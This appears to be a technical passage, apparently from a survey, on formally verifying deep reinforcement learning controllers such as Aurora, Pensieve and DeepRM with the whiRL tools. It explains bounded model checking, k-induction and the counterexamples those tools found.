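The property still fails if the user adds the rule r = q/2 to T and runs the query again. The solver finds a loop in which every reading is 0, which satisfies the rule because half of 0 is 0. On a link with no delay, the controller waits forever for an improvement that is impossible. A spurious counterexample therefore doesn't show whether the property holds, so the user has to tighten T and run the query again.

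Making T too strict is the more dangerous mistake, because an UNSAT answer could then be wrong about the real system. For example, if other traffic can hold the delay at 0.5, the rule r = q/2 excludes this case, and the solver will never report that loop.

Pensieve's transition relation shows how much a practical model can leave open. Eliyahu and colleagues define it by four conditions:

1. The download history shifts by one place.
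2. The number of chunks left falls by one.
3. The last bitrate recorded in the new state is the one that the network chose in the old state.
4. The size of the last chunk, as reflected in the newest throughput, also matches that choice.

None of these conditions connects the buffer level in one state with the level in the next. A real player uses up buffered video while a chunk downloads, then adds that chunk's four seconds to the buffer. If the buffer holds 20 seconds and the next chunk takes 1 second to download, the buffer should rise to 23 seconds, but the four conditions would also allow it to drop to 4 seconds. Any counterexample from this model therefore needs to be checked for realistic buffer levels.

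For Aurora, T requires the history to shift correctly but does not model how a link turns a sending rate into delay and loss. T therefore allows unrealistic runs in which the link stays idle while the sender keeps speeding up, although the sender would eventually fill it. This omission matters less when checking for wasted capacity, because a link can quite plausibly stay idle while the sender holds or cuts its rate.

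Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that a user could also add manual override rules, which sit outside the network, to the transition relation T. The user could then check the whole system, which would answer one objection to the 2019 results.

These checks depend on the user writing T, B and G correctly, since the solver can only check the query it receives. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents a concise Python-like language for writing such queries and traces one of whiRL's Aurora results to a wrongly encoded property.

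### Violations that a bounded search misses

An UNSAT answer for one value of k does not rule out violations that need more than k states. Suppose the delay in the small example starts at 0, can rise by at most 0.1 per step, and counts as bad when it reaches 1. The shortest path to a bad state is (0, 0), (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0.2) and so on up to (0.9, 1), which is eleven states. A search with k = 10 returns UNSAT and gives no indication that a search with k = 11 would find the violation. Similarly, a search of k states cannot find a loop that needs more than k.

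A larger k does not help the liveness query find endless runs that never repeat a state. With the original small controller, suppose each new reading lies halfway between the last one and 1, so that r = (1 + q)/2. Starting from (0, 0.5), the readings are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, always rising but never reaching 1. The delay never falls, so N is −0.1 at every step and the controller never raises its rate. But no state repeats, so the query from this starting point is UNSAT for every k.

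Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave such runs to future work. The bounded liveness query would return SAT here for any k, but each result would show only that the controller failed to speed up within k states.

BMC is therefore much better at finding violations than at proving that there are none. It can prove a property completely only when every run is short enough for k to cover, as with a video of a few chunks. A congestion controller's runs have no length limit. Later that year, *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added k-induction, which can prove a property for runs of any length.

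### Which controllers the method covers

whiRL requires a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The argument from loops depends on this. If a controller picks its actions at random and has a 10 per cent chance of speeding up at each step, it will almost certainly leave the loop. The chance that it is still there after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. For such a controller, the useful question is how likely a long wait is.

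Eliyahu and colleagues defend the restriction to deterministic policies with a standard result. A Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, always has a deterministic policy that earns the highest expected reward. But this result assumes that the controller observes the full state of its environment. Aurora observes only its own recent statistics, not the link's capacity or the other senders, so a random element may improve the performance of a controller like this.

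The researchers also say that many learned controllers use randomness because it makes the agent try different actions during training and can keep an imperfect policy from getting stuck. They replaced the random policies of Pensieve and DeepRM with variants that always take the highest-scoring action, and checked those. A loop in such a variant does not show that the original would get stuck in the same place.

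Probabilistic model checking, which computes how likely an event is, was suggested as a way to handle random policies and has since been applied to neural controllers. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) cites MOSAIC, a method that models the controller and its environment together as a Markov decision process and checks statements about probabilities.

The network must also be feedforward, meaning that its output depends only on its current input. A recurrent network stores information about earlier inputs, so the same input can lead to different decisions. A state that contained only the input would therefore not determine what happens next. Eliyahu and colleagues left recurrent networks to future work.

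The third restriction came from the solver. In 2021, Marabou and most similar tools could handle only piecewise-linear functions, both in the network and in the conditions I, T, B and G. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore advised designers who want a verifiable controller to use ReLUs and to avoid inputs that depend on each other, as Pensieve's throughputs and download times do.

Newer tools have relaxed this restriction. The second version of Marabou (Wu, 2024) also handles non-linear constraints. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports direct checks of hyperbolic-tangent networks that mark out safe regions for a control system. On identically trained networks, these checks were much faster than SMT-based ones and scaled to larger networks. A researcher repeating the Aurora study today might therefore be able to check the original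 type of network, although the 2021 results apply only to the retrained ReLU version.

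## 2021: what the checks found in Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues used whiRL to check four requirements on Aurora. They retrained its network with ReLUs in place of hyperbolic tangents, and the new network's rewards were similar to the original's. The checks allowed any possible history of ten intervals as a starting point.

### The four properties

All four properties concern links with low, steady delay. In each of the ten intervals, the latency gradient must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01. If the lowest delay so far is 50 milliseconds, a latency ratio of 1.01 means half a millisecond of extra delay. A latency gradient of 0.01 means delay is growing by 10 milliseconds per second.

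The properties differ in the sending ratio and in the output that counts as a failure:

| Property | Requirement | Type | Sending ratios | Output in a violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | do not stay at one rate forever | liveness | all equal to 1 | always 0 | no violation for k up to 10 |
| 2 | eventually raise the rate | liveness | all equal to 1 | never positive | violated at k = 2 |
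| 3 | cut the rate at the next step | safety | all at least 2 | 0 or positive | violated at k = 1 |
| 4 | eventually cut the rate | liveness | all at least 2 | never negative | no violation for k up to 8, then timeout |

At a sending ratio of r, the fraction of packets lost is 1 − 1/r, or zero at a ratio of 1, half at 2 and three quarters at 4.

Heavy loss usually comes with long delays, because packets wait in a queue before the queue overflows. Amir and colleagues explain that a link with a shallow buffer can have heavy loss without long delays, because it has almost no room for a queue. The link drops the excess packets at once, and the rest arrive on time.

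whiRL ran on a single thread of a 2.5 GHz processor. Properties 1, 2 and 3 took seconds. Property 4 took seconds for k up to 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and k = 8. At k = 9 and k = 10, it reached the limit of 24 hours without an answer.

The width of the ranges probably explains much of this difference. Properties 1 and 2 fix the sending ratios and let the other inputs barely vary, so the solver can establish early that many neurons are always active or always inactive. Property 4 allows any sending ratio from 2 upwards, which leaves more neurons undecided, and at k = 8 the joined network has 8 × 48 = 384 neurons. Property 3 has the same wide ranges but needs only one copy of the network.

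### Slowing down on an idle link

In the counterexample to property 2, the link is excellent, with delay close to its minimum and no packet loss. Aurora still keeps lowering the sending rate until it reaches the lowest rate allowed, and then holds it there.

This could plausibly happen on a real link. Suppose a sender uses 5 Mbps of a 50 Mbps link. Every packet arrives and no queue forms, so the latency gradient is about 0 and the other two statistics are about 1. If the network outputs −1, the rate falls to 5 / 1.025, or 4.88 Mbps. The three statistics stay the same, so the network receives the same input and outputs −1 again. After 28 intervals the rate has halved, and after 93 it is down to 0.5 Mbps.

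Aurora's input does not show when it is sending too slowly, because the statistics are all relative and do not include the sending rate. A sender at 1 per cent of capacity can therefore have the same inputs as one at 90 per cent. Sending too fast does show up in the input, because delay or loss rises.

Aurora's state does not include the sending rate, which is also why whiRL could find this failure as a loop. In Aurora, unlike in Custard, the rate can fall while the state repeats.

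The counterexample depends little on the gaps in whiRL's model of the network, because a sender that slows down helps keep the link idle.

The readings don't prove that the link is idle. The latency ratio compares the current delay with the lowest delay seen on the same connection, so it is still about 1 if other traffic has kept a queue at a constant length since the connection began. But the sender can only find out by trying a higher rate, and property 2 just requires it to do so eventually.

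Aurora's reward does not encourage this behaviour. On a link with a capacity of 400 packets per second and a latency of 0.1 seconds, sending at full capacity earns 3,900 points per interval, while sending 40 packets per second earns 300.

The training conditions may explain this failure. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on links with random loss of up to 5 per cent, and property 2 requires ten intervals without a lost packet. If ten intervals carry 200 packets and the link loses 2.5 per cent at random, the probability that all 200 arrive is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Ten intervals without loss may therefore have been rare in training, even though senders often began well below the link's capacity. Eliyahu and colleagues found the failure at every stage of training they checked, so more training of the same kind did not help.

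In Jay and colleagues' own tests, the original Aurora used nearly all of the capacity on links without random loss. This seems to conflict with the counterexample but doesn't refute it, because the tests involved a different trained network. Real packet processing in the test setup also added about 1 millisecond of noise to the latency, or about 3 per cent on the 30-millisecond links that most of the tests used. Ten latency ratios in a row below 1.01 may therefore have been uncommon.

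Random actions would not repair the fault either. Eliyahu and colleagues treat Aurora as deterministic, but in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026), Zangooei, Weil and colleagues describe the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution from which Aurora draws its action. They use a standard deviation of 0.5. With a mean of −0.1, about 42 per cent of draws would be positive and raise the rate. The other 58 per cent would lower it, and by more on average, so the rate would still drift downwards.

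The evidence for this failure is not entirely settled, because Amir and colleagues later reported a proof that seems to contradict it.

### How much property 1 says

Property 1 is a weak requirement, since only an output of exactly 0 can violate it. Neither property 1 nor property 2 sets a minimum speed for changing the rate. A network that always output 0.000001 would satisfy both, but it would need about 28 million intervals to double its rate.

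The result for property 1 still shows that the network either speeds up on all steady histories within the ranges or slows down on all of them. In a steady history, all ten intervals have the same latency gradient and the same latency ratio. An output of 0 on any steady history would have violated property 1, since the state could repeat forever. whiRL found no violation, and, as in the 2019 check on Custard, the output cannot change sign without passing through 0.

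The 2019 check left these possibilities open for Custard, but the counterexample to property 2 settles the question for Aurora. Under the liveness formula, a loop with k = 2 has a single repeating state, so its history is steady. The output on this history is not positive, and property 1 rules out 0, so it is negative. The network therefore slows down on every steady history within the ranges, including the perfect one, with a latency gradient of 0 and both ratios equal to 1.

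The solver's counterexample might be physically impossible, because whiRL treats the latency gradient and the latency ratio as independent, although both come from the same delays. A constant gradient of 0.01 means that the delay grows by 10 milliseconds every second. The latency ratio would soon exceed 1.01, so a loop with that gradient could not last. The perfect history is physically possible, since any idle link with a constant delay produces it.

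Eliyahu and colleagues also describe loops of length 2, in which two different sets of readings alternate. If their counterexample was one of these, it shows that the rate falls on a link with alternating readings, but does not establish what the network does on a steady one.

### Holding the rate under heavy loss

In the counterexample to property 3, at least half of the packets were lost in each of the ten intervals, and the loss rate fluctuated. The neural network's output was 0, so the sender did not change its sending rate.

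The violation of property 3 probably depended on the fluctuation. A steady history with heavy loss would count as a loop under property 4, and whiRL found no loop in which the network fails to cut its rate. The network therefore cuts its rate on every steady history within the ranges, however high the loss, so a violation of property 3 requires at least one statistic to vary from interval to interval.

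Some similar histories may well lead to a slightly positive output, which would raise the rate. The query allowed any output of 0 or more, and solvers that use the simplex method often stop at the boundary of the allowed range, so an output of exactly 0 does not show that holding the rate is the network's worst behavior.

A single missed cut in the sending rate does little harm, because the network gets new readings in the next interval and can react then if the sender is still too fast. Property 4 addresses the more serious possibility that the network never reacts. The check found no violation up to k = 8, which rules out short repeating patterns of loss, but not longer ones or patterns that never repeat.

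whiRL did not check whether a real connection could produce the history in the counterexample, because it accepted every history as a starting point. Training would seldom have produced one. Random loss of 5 per cent gives a sending ratio of only 1.05. Senders started at no more than 150 per cent of the link's capacity, which on a link with almost no queue gives a ratio of 1.5, or about 1.6 with random loss added. To reach 2, the sender would have had to speed up from there. At an output of 1, that takes about twelve intervals, which might happen early in training but is unlikely once a policy has learned to avoid loss.

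Outside training, a sudden drop in capacity could have this effect. Jay and colleagues tested Aurora on a link whose capacity varied between 16 and 32 Mbps. A sender using all 32 Mbps when the capacity fell to 16 would briefly have a sending ratio of 2, but its first rate cut would bring the ratio below 2. For the ratio to stay at 2 or more for ten intervals while the sender responds with an output of −1 each time, the capacity must fall to about 40 per cent of the sending rate or less. Mobile links can lose that much capacity, and a shallow buffer would keep the delay low. Histories of this kind are therefore possible, but the particular fluctuations in the counterexample may not be.

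The requirement also assumes that congestion causes the loss. If loss is random, slowing down does not reduce the share of packets lost. Suppose again that a link carries 400 packets per second with a latency of 0.1 seconds. If the sender transmits 800 per second and the link drops half, the reward is 4,000 − 100 − 1,000 = 2,900. Halving the rate ends the loss and raises the reward to 3,900. But if the link loses half of all packets at random, a sender transmitting 400 per second gets a reward of 2,000 − 100 − 1,000 = 900, and halving its rate lowers the reward to −100.

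When delay is low and loss is heavy, Aurora's ten readings may look much the same whether the cause is congestion or random loss. Congestion is more likely at this level of loss, because Jay and colleagues consider random loss of 0 to 5 per cent to cover the full range expected for most Internet traffic. Property 3 is therefore a reasonable rule for nearly all real links, but it is less obviously right than property 2.

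Amir and colleagues trained several more versions of Aurora, all of which earned similar rewards, and found that the conditions for this failure varied. In some versions, it occurred only when the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, as when loss swings between 50 and 75 per cent. In others, it depended on how high the ratios were.

### The choice of constants

Eliyahu and colleagues call the constants in their properties "somewhat arbitrary". They give no specific reason for setting the limit on the latency ratio at 1.01 rather than 1.005 or 1.05.

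A counterexample remains valid if the ranges become wider, because the wider ranges still contain it, and an UNSAT answer remains valid if they become narrower. The failure to cut the rate under heavy loss would therefore persist if property 3 covered sending ratios down to 1.5, but it might disappear if the threshold rose to 3. For property 4, lowering the threshold to 1.5 could reveal a violation that the original query excluded.

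The failure to speed up is the least sensitive to the constants. Widening the ranges that define "excellent conditions" cannot remove it, and neither can narrowing them if the counterexample was a steady history, because the network then also slows down on the perfect history, which any such definition would include.

Zangooei and colleagues argue more broadly that whiRL and similar tools check properties only around hand-picked points, which covers little of the input space and requires expert effort. This is largely fair for properties 1 and 2, because only 20 of the 30 inputs can vary, and only within very narrow limits. It is less accurate for properties 3 and 4, which set no upper limit on the sending ratio. Coverage does affect the results. When Zangooei and colleagues checked another ReLU version of Aurora, three different properties held over 70 per cent of each input's range but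 failed over the full range.

Another option is to derive the ranges from recorded behaviour. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, which generates requirements from observations and produced one for congestion control. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not decide within ten minutes whether any of three Aurora networks, including the original, met that requirement.

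### Results for other Aurora networks

A benchmark from 2024 suggests how much these verdicts depend on the trained network. Lin, He and colleagues, in *NN4SysBench*, retrained Aurora in several sizes and kept the hyperbolic tangents. They wrote requirements similar to whiRL's and generated ten test cases for each. The NN4SysBench website lists the results for two of the networks:

| Requirement | Original layout, about 1,500 parameters | Larger network, about 4,100 parameters |
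|---|---|---|
| do not slow down in good conditions | holds in all 10 cases | fails in all 10 |
| do not speed up in bad conditions | fails in all 10 cases | holds in 6, fails in 4 |
| eventually speed up after conditions improve | holds in all 10 cases | fails in all 10 |

The larger network slows down in good conditions, as the network in the 2021 study did. The network with Aurora's original layout passes those cases but speeds up when it should not. Aurora's design therefore does not always produce the fault on idle links, and the fault is not limited to networks with ReLUs.

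Lin and colleagues warn that a violation in a retrained network does not necessarily mean the original is unsafe. The same caution applies to whiRL's results. Lin and colleagues also describe many of their requirements as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". A brief slowdown on an idle link violates the first kind of requirement, but a sender that stays at its minimum rate while the link is empty has failed at its main task.

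## 2021: what the checks found in Pensieve and DeepRM

Eliyahu and colleagues also ran whiRL on Pensieve and DeepRM. A video has a known number of chunks, so for Pensieve they could follow a whole stream from the first decision to the last. For DeepRM they reused the four single-decision requirements from 2019.

### Why Pensieve needs bounded liveness

The number of chunks left in the video falls with every decision, so no Pensieve state can recur, and a search for loops would find nothing however badly the network behaved. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore checked bounded liveness by searching for runs of k states, none of them good.

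For a short video, the limit on length doesn't matter. If the video has k + 1 chunks and the first has already arrived, k states cover every remaining decision, so there are no later decisions in which the network could do better.

Each run begins with a single chunk in the download history, fetched at the default bitrate, the second lowest of the six. Each decision adds one chunk, so the history is first full in the eighth state. Eliyahu and colleagues checked every k from 2 to 8, so their runs mostly cover the opening seconds of a stream. The 2019 queries covered only full histories.

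As before, SD is the lowest bitrate and HD the highest. A violation must meet the conditions below in all k states:

| Property | Buffer | Past download times | Decision in a violation | Result for k from 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (good connection) | at least 4 seconds | under 4 seconds | SD every time | violated for every k |
| 2 (poor connection) | 4 seconds | over 4 seconds | above SD every time | no violation |

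Both requirements are lenient. The network satisfies property 1 if it picks any bitrate above SD even once, and it satisfies property 2 if it picks SD even once. The 2019 checks required Pensieve to pick the right bitrate at one particular decision, and it failed both.

The two results on poor connections are compatible. In the 2019 counterexamples, all the recent chunks were in SD. Such a history cannot occur in a violation of property 2, which consists entirely of choices above SD.

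### A whole video at the lowest quality

For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a video lasting 4(k + 1) seconds (12 to 36 seconds) in which every chunk after the first arrives at the lowest quality, despite fast downloads.

Checking the two properties took from a few seconds at k = 2 to about an hour at k = 8. Eight copies of Pensieve's network have 3,072 neurons by Eliyahu and colleagues' counts, eight times as many as the Aurora query that took hours at the same k. The empty history entries and fixed inputs probably made the Pensieve query easier.

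Pensieve's reward function gives these runs low scores. In the simplest version of the function, the 36-second video scores 2.7 points if Pensieve drops to SD after the first chunk and stays there, and 6.75 if it stays at the default bitrate of 750 kilobits per second. The video scores 31.6 if Pensieve switches to HD after the first chunk and the connection is fast enough to avoid freezing.

But the condition on download times does not guarantee a fast connection, because SD chunks are small. Each contains only 1.2 megabits, so its download time shows what the connection could sustain:

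| Download time of an SD chunk | Throughput | Highest bitrate the connection can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.4 Mbps | 300 kbps (SD) |
| 1.5 seconds | 0.8 Mbps | 750 kbps |
| 0.8 seconds | 1.5 Mbps | 1,200 kbps |
| 0.25 seconds | 4.8 Mbps | 4,300 kbps (HD) |

When each chunk takes 3 seconds to download, SD is the right choice, but the run would still count as a violation of property 1. Eliyahu and colleagues write that the inputs in their counterexamples showed the network could and should have picked higher bitrates, but they do not give the download times.

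The first chunk offers some support for their view. It contains 3 megabits at the default bitrate and arrived in less than 4 seconds, so the connection delivered more than 0.75 Mbps. The network's first decision was to switch away from a bitrate that the connection had just sustained. A cautious controller might do the same once or twice with only 4 seconds in the buffer, but doing so until the end of the video is harder to defend.

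### How realistic the counterexamples are

Pensieve's throughputs and download times are related by a multiplication that Marabou cannot express, so Eliyahu and colleagues held one of the two constant. They do not specify which, but in 2019 it was the download time.

A violation of property 1 found with fixed download times is still a violation, regardless of what happens at other download times. The result for property 2 covers only the download times that the researchers tried, so it is weaker than their statement that the property holds for these values of k. Amir and colleagues later proved a version of property 2 for download times from 4 to 15 seconds.

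A fixed download time can also produce an odd history. If every chunk takes exactly 1 second, the first chunk arrives at 3 Mbps and each SD chunk at 1.2 Mbps, so the connection appears to lose 60 per cent of its speed just when the neural network lowers the quality. On a link with a constant speed of 3 Mbps, each SD chunk would take 0.4 seconds, and the neural network would receive different inputs.

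The buffer raises a similar doubt, because whiRL's model does not connect one buffer level with the next. With downloads of 1 second, the buffer should grow from 4 seconds at the first decision to 25 at the eighth, but the solver may have kept it nearly empty throughout. A network that picks SD with 4 seconds of video buffered might well pick a higher resolution with 25.

Replaying the counterexamples in Pensieve's simulator would be an easy way to resolve both doubts. The simulator would compute the download times and buffer levels from a given link speed, and the replay would show whether the network stays at SD.

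The videos in the counterexamples are also unusually short. Pensieve's test video lasts 193 seconds, or about 48 chunks. If the network trained only on videos of that length, it always had about 47 chunks left at its first decision, compared with eight in the longest counterexample. Short clips are common online, so a failure on them would matter, but the checks do not show how Pensieve performs on videos of the usual length.

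The original Pensieve outputs a probability for each bitrate, while the variant in these checks always takes the highest-scoring one. SD can have the highest score without being very likely. If its probability were 60 per cent at each of eight decisions, a Pensieve that sampled from its probabilities would pick SD all eight times in 1.7 per cent of streams; at 95 per cent, it would do so in 66 per cent. Anyone with the network can compute the actual probabilities by running it on the counterexample.

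The finding is still plausible, because the 2019 queries had already revealed the same fault with a different kind of history. The exact sequences that whiRL returned are less certain than the general fault.

### Does the penalty for freezing explain the difference?

Eliyahu and colleagues speculate that property 2 holds and property 1 fails because Pensieve's reward function penalises freezing so heavily. They suggest that a stronger incentive to use the available bandwidth might help.

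This explanation is plausible for connections of moderate speed. Over the 36-second video, staying at the default bitrate earns 4.05 points more than dropping to SD, but one second of freezing subtracts 4.3. SD is therefore the better choice if the expected freezing at the default bitrate is even one second. The explanation is weaker for connections that can sustain HD, where choosing SD loses 28.9 points, as much as 6.7 seconds of freezing would.

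The researchers also checked Pensieve at different stages of a ten-episode training run. What held for the final network already held very early in training. They take this as a sign that networks quickly learn to avoid outcomes that carry large penalties. But any network with a general tendency towards SD would pass property 2 and fail property 1, whatever the cause of that tendency.

Gaps in the training data are another possible cause. Pensieve's designers left out connections where the highest bitrate is always right, so the network may never have learned to recognise them.

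The penalty for jumps in quality may also contribute. Suppose the last chunk was in SD, at 0.3 Mbps, and n chunks remain. Switching to a higher bitrate of b Mbps for the rest of the video gains n · (b − 0.3) points in quality and loses b − 0.3 for the jump, a net gain of (n − 1) · (b − 0.3). This is zero when one chunk is left, so leaving SD for the final chunk doesn't increase the reward, however fast the connection is. In a video of a few chunks, a network that has dropped to SD gains little by switching back up.

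Retraining could separate these causes. One set of networks would use smaller penalties for freezing and keep everything else the same. Each penalty value would need several networks because training runs differ. If the explanation is right, violations of property 1 should disappear as the penalty falls, and violations of property 2 should eventually appear. A second set would keep the original penalty but add fast connections and short videos to the training data. A third would remove the penalty for jumps.

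A simpler reward function would make the first experiment cleaner. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a learned bitrate controller for Facebook's video platform. Its reward is a weighted combination of only the bitrate and the stall time, so changing one weight would directly shift the balance between quality and freezing.

More recent evidence suggests that the penalty does not make Pensieve cautious in all conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) reports that on connections with very low bandwidth for long periods, Pensieve picked an average of 465.6 kilobits per second, while a reference oracle picked 304.2. In the largest mismatch, Pensieve picked HD on a connection of 0.001 Mbps. That speed is far below anything in Pensieve's original training data, and even an SD chunk would take 20 minutes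 to arrive.

This does not contradict the result for property 2, because one SD choice in a run is enough to satisfy that property. The next bitrate above SD is 750, so an average of 465.6 means Pensieve chose something above SD in at most 37 per cent of its decisions. But a controller that had learned only to avoid freezing would not request HD on a very poor connection, so the HD requests favour an explanation that includes the training data.

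### DeepRM's four properties

The cluster and the two kinds of job were the same as in 2019. According to Amir and colleagues, the DeepRM variant in these checks had a queue of five places instead of the original's ten.

All four requirements are safety properties, and whiRL settled each in several seconds at k = 1. Eliyahu and colleagues also defined a transition relation for DeepRM, but a check at k = 1 covers only one decision and doesn't use it. Longer checks would have needed a better relation, because theirs keeps the queue unchanged after the network waits, so no new jobs can arrive.

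The results are not entirely clear, because the paper contradicts itself. It says that whiRL proved property 1 and found counterexamples to properties 2, 3 and 4. It then describes the proved property as the one about a single large job and an empty cluster, which in its own list is property 2. The table shows both readings:

| Property | Cluster | Waiting jobs | Wrong decision | If the numbers are right | If the description is right |
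|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half in use | five small | wait | holds | violated |
| 2 | empty | one large | wait | violated | holds |
| 3 | full | five small | anything but wait | violated | violated |
| 4 | full | five large | anything but wait | violated | violated |

### Requests for jobs that do not fit

Properties 3 and 4 fail under both readings. In each case the network asks for a job when the cluster is full.

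A request to schedule a large job on a full cluster is harmless, because the job never fits and DeepRM's simulator treats the request as a decision to wait.

Requesting a small job may have a different effect from waiting. Mao and colleagues explain that a valid request reserves the first time step at which the job can run to completion, which may be in the future. If the cluster is full now but has a free unit three steps later, a request for a small job books that unit. This decision is reasonable, but it would violate property 3. If the cluster is full for all 20 steps, the request again has the same effect as waiting.

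On a real cluster, the consequences depend on the software that carries out the network's decisions. If the software rejects the request and tries again at the next time step, nothing is lost. If it queries the network again immediately, a deterministic network repeats the same request until its input changes. If it starts the job without checking for space, it would overload the machines, and jobs could run out of memory and crash, but a single test for free resources prevents this.

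The same behavior could be more harmful in a situation that none of the four properties covers. Suppose half the cluster is free, and one large job and one small job are waiting. If the network selects the large job, the simulator ends the time step, and the small job has to wait even though there is room for it.

### Failures to start a job

The contradiction in the paper matters because properties 1 and 2 have very different consequences.

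A violation of property 1 delays five small jobs that would all fit. Each job lasts one time step, so waiting one step doubles its slowdown from 1 to 2. The network may start the small jobs at the next step, because its picture of the cluster changes as the running jobs progress.

In a violation of property 2, the network leaves a large job waiting while the whole cluster is idle. No running job can finish, so if no new job arrives, the next input is identical to the last one. A deterministic network then waits again, and the large job never starts. This one wrong decision is therefore also a loop with a single state, like the one that Kazak and colleagues looked for in Custard.

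The problem matters most when the deterministic variant runs on a quiet cluster. The original DeepRM's random choices would probably start the job eventually, and on a busy cluster new arrivals would change the input.

The evidence on which reading is correct is mixed. In 2019, the large-job property was the only one of the four that held, which supports the description. But Eliyahu and colleagues trained a new variant, and separate training runs can produce networks with different faults.

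Amir and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, give a third version, in which the property that held concerns small jobs in an empty cluster. This combines the jobs of property 1 with the cluster of property 2. They also proved that their DeepRM network scores the second job above waiting whenever identical jobs fill the queue, however busy the cluster is. If this was the same network, property 1 held, which agrees with the numbers. However, they used the same settings as the 2021 study but may have trained a different network, and their proof does not cover a queue with a single job.

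Even a proof of property 2 would be slightly weaker than the paper suggests. Eliyahu and colleagues conclude that the network will schedule the large job, but their query only rules out the decision to wait. With one job in a queue of five places, the network could also pick an empty place, which would satisfy the query without starting the job.

Rerunning the queries on the published networks would settle the matter. Property 2 may not require a solver. If the input shows every free unit as 0, only one input image represents an empty cluster with one large job in a given place and no backlog, so running the network once on that image gives the answer.

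## Late 2021: proofs for runs of any length, and a conflict over Aurora

whiRL's bounded search could rarely prove a property of a controller whose runs have no length limit. Amir and colleagues addressed this in whiRL 2.0, which they presented in October 2021. The new version still uses Marabou and keeps the bounded search of the original tool, now called whiRL 1.0. It adds a proof method called k-induction, a way to ignore selected inputs, and a search for the point at which a property begins to fail.

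The whiRL 2.0 paper reported a proof that Aurora always eventually speeds up on an idle link, but Eliyahu and colleagues had reported a counterexample to the same requirement.

### Proof by k-induction

For a liveness property, the k-induction query is

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

The formula holds if there are k consecutive states, none of them good. Unlike whiRL 1.0's liveness query, it doesn't require x₁ to be an initial state or the run to return to an earlier state.

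With fewer conditions, the query is easier to satisfy, so an UNSAT answer proves more. If a controller could run forever without reaching a good state, any k consecutive states from that run would satisfy the formula. UNSAT therefore rules out every such run, including endless runs that never repeat a state, which whiRL 1.0 could not find. It also proves that every stretch of k consecutive states contains a good one.

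A SAT answer is inconclusive unless the run forms a loop that the controller can really enter. The k states may be unreachable in any real run, or the controller may reach a good state one step later. The user then has to try a larger k.

The small controller used earlier to explain whiRL 1.0 can illustrate this. Its state (p, q) holds the last two delay readings, each between 0 and 1, and is good if the output N is positive. Suppose its network is now

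N = 0.6 − ReLU(q − p),

so the controller raises its rate unless the delay has just jumped by at least 0.6.

At k = 1, the state (0, 0.6) gives N = 0, which is not good, so the answer is SAT. At k = 2, a SAT answer would require states (p, q) and (q, r) with q ≥ p + 0.6 and r ≥ q + 0.6. Since p is at least 0, r would have to be at least 1.2, which is out of range, so the answer is UNSAT. This settles what happens in runs of any length, using two copies of a one-neuron network.

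If the threshold is 0.4 instead of 0.6, the readings 0, 0.4 and 0.8 give two consecutive states that are not good, so k = 2 is not enough. Three in a row would need a total rise of 1.2, so the query is UNSAT at k = 3. For a threshold d, the proof needs the smallest k with k·d > 1. A threshold of 0.01 would need 101 copies of the network, even though the property still holds.

For a safety property, the solver searches for a stretch of states that ends in a bad one, and bounded model checking (BMC) covers the start of the run. Suppose a delay starts at 0.2, halves at every step, and counts as bad above 0.9. A search for a single bad state returns SAT, because a reading of 0.95 is bad. But any bad reading would have to follow one above 1.8, which is out of range. A bad reading could therefore only be the first in a run, and BMC rules that out because every run starts at 0.2.

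whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods, starting at k = 1. It stops with a violation if BMC returns SAT, and with a proof if k-induction returns UNSAT. Otherwise it increases k by 1 and repeats both checks until it reaches a time limit.

The procedure would run forever on some questions, such as the earlier example in which the delay keeps rising towards 1 and the small controller never speeds up. In that example, BMC never finds a repeated state, and k-induction always finds k states, none of them good.

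In Aurora's model every state is an initial state, so the k-induction query is the same as a bounded liveness query with m = 1, which whiRL 1.0 could already express. Amir and colleagues added the argument that an UNSAT answer also covers infinite runs.

These queries give the solver a larger space to search than the loop queries did. Without a loop, two successive Aurora states contain 33 independent numbers, rather than the six in a two-state loop, and five successive states contain 42.

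### Ignoring some of the inputs

A decision may depend on only a few of the network's inputs. whiRL 2.0 lets the user choose inputs to ignore, a technique called abstraction. The solver can then give those inputs any value within their bounds. Each state of the simplified model stands for many original states, and one simplified state can follow another if at least one of its original states can follow one of the other's.

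This is another over-approximation, so whiRL 2.0 accepts an UNSAT answer but returns to the original query if the counterexample is spurious.

Suppose the small controller computes N = q + 0.1·p − 0.3, and N must be positive whenever the newest reading q is at least 0.4. If the solver ignores the older reading p, the lowest possible output is 0.4 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.1, so it returns UNSAT. This result also shows that p doesn't matter for this requirement.

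Now suppose the requirement covers only steady delays of at least 0.28, so p = q. The lowest output is then 0.28 + 0.028 − 0.3 = 0.008, and the requirement holds. But if the solver ignores p, it can combine q = 0.28 with p = 0 and get −0.02. This counterexample is spurious because its delay is not steady.

Amir and colleagues see abstraction partly as a way to understand a policy. For example, if a property of Aurora held regardless of what the five oldest intervals contained, the relevant decisions would depend only on the five newest. They used abstraction for Pensieve and DeepRM but not for Aurora.

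### Searching for the tipping point

Eliyahu and colleagues had called their constants somewhat arbitrary and suggested invariants as a remedy. In model checking, an invariant divides the states into two sets so that no step leads from the first into the second. If the first set contains every initial state and the second contains every bad state, no run can reach a bad state. No algorithm can find such a division for every system.

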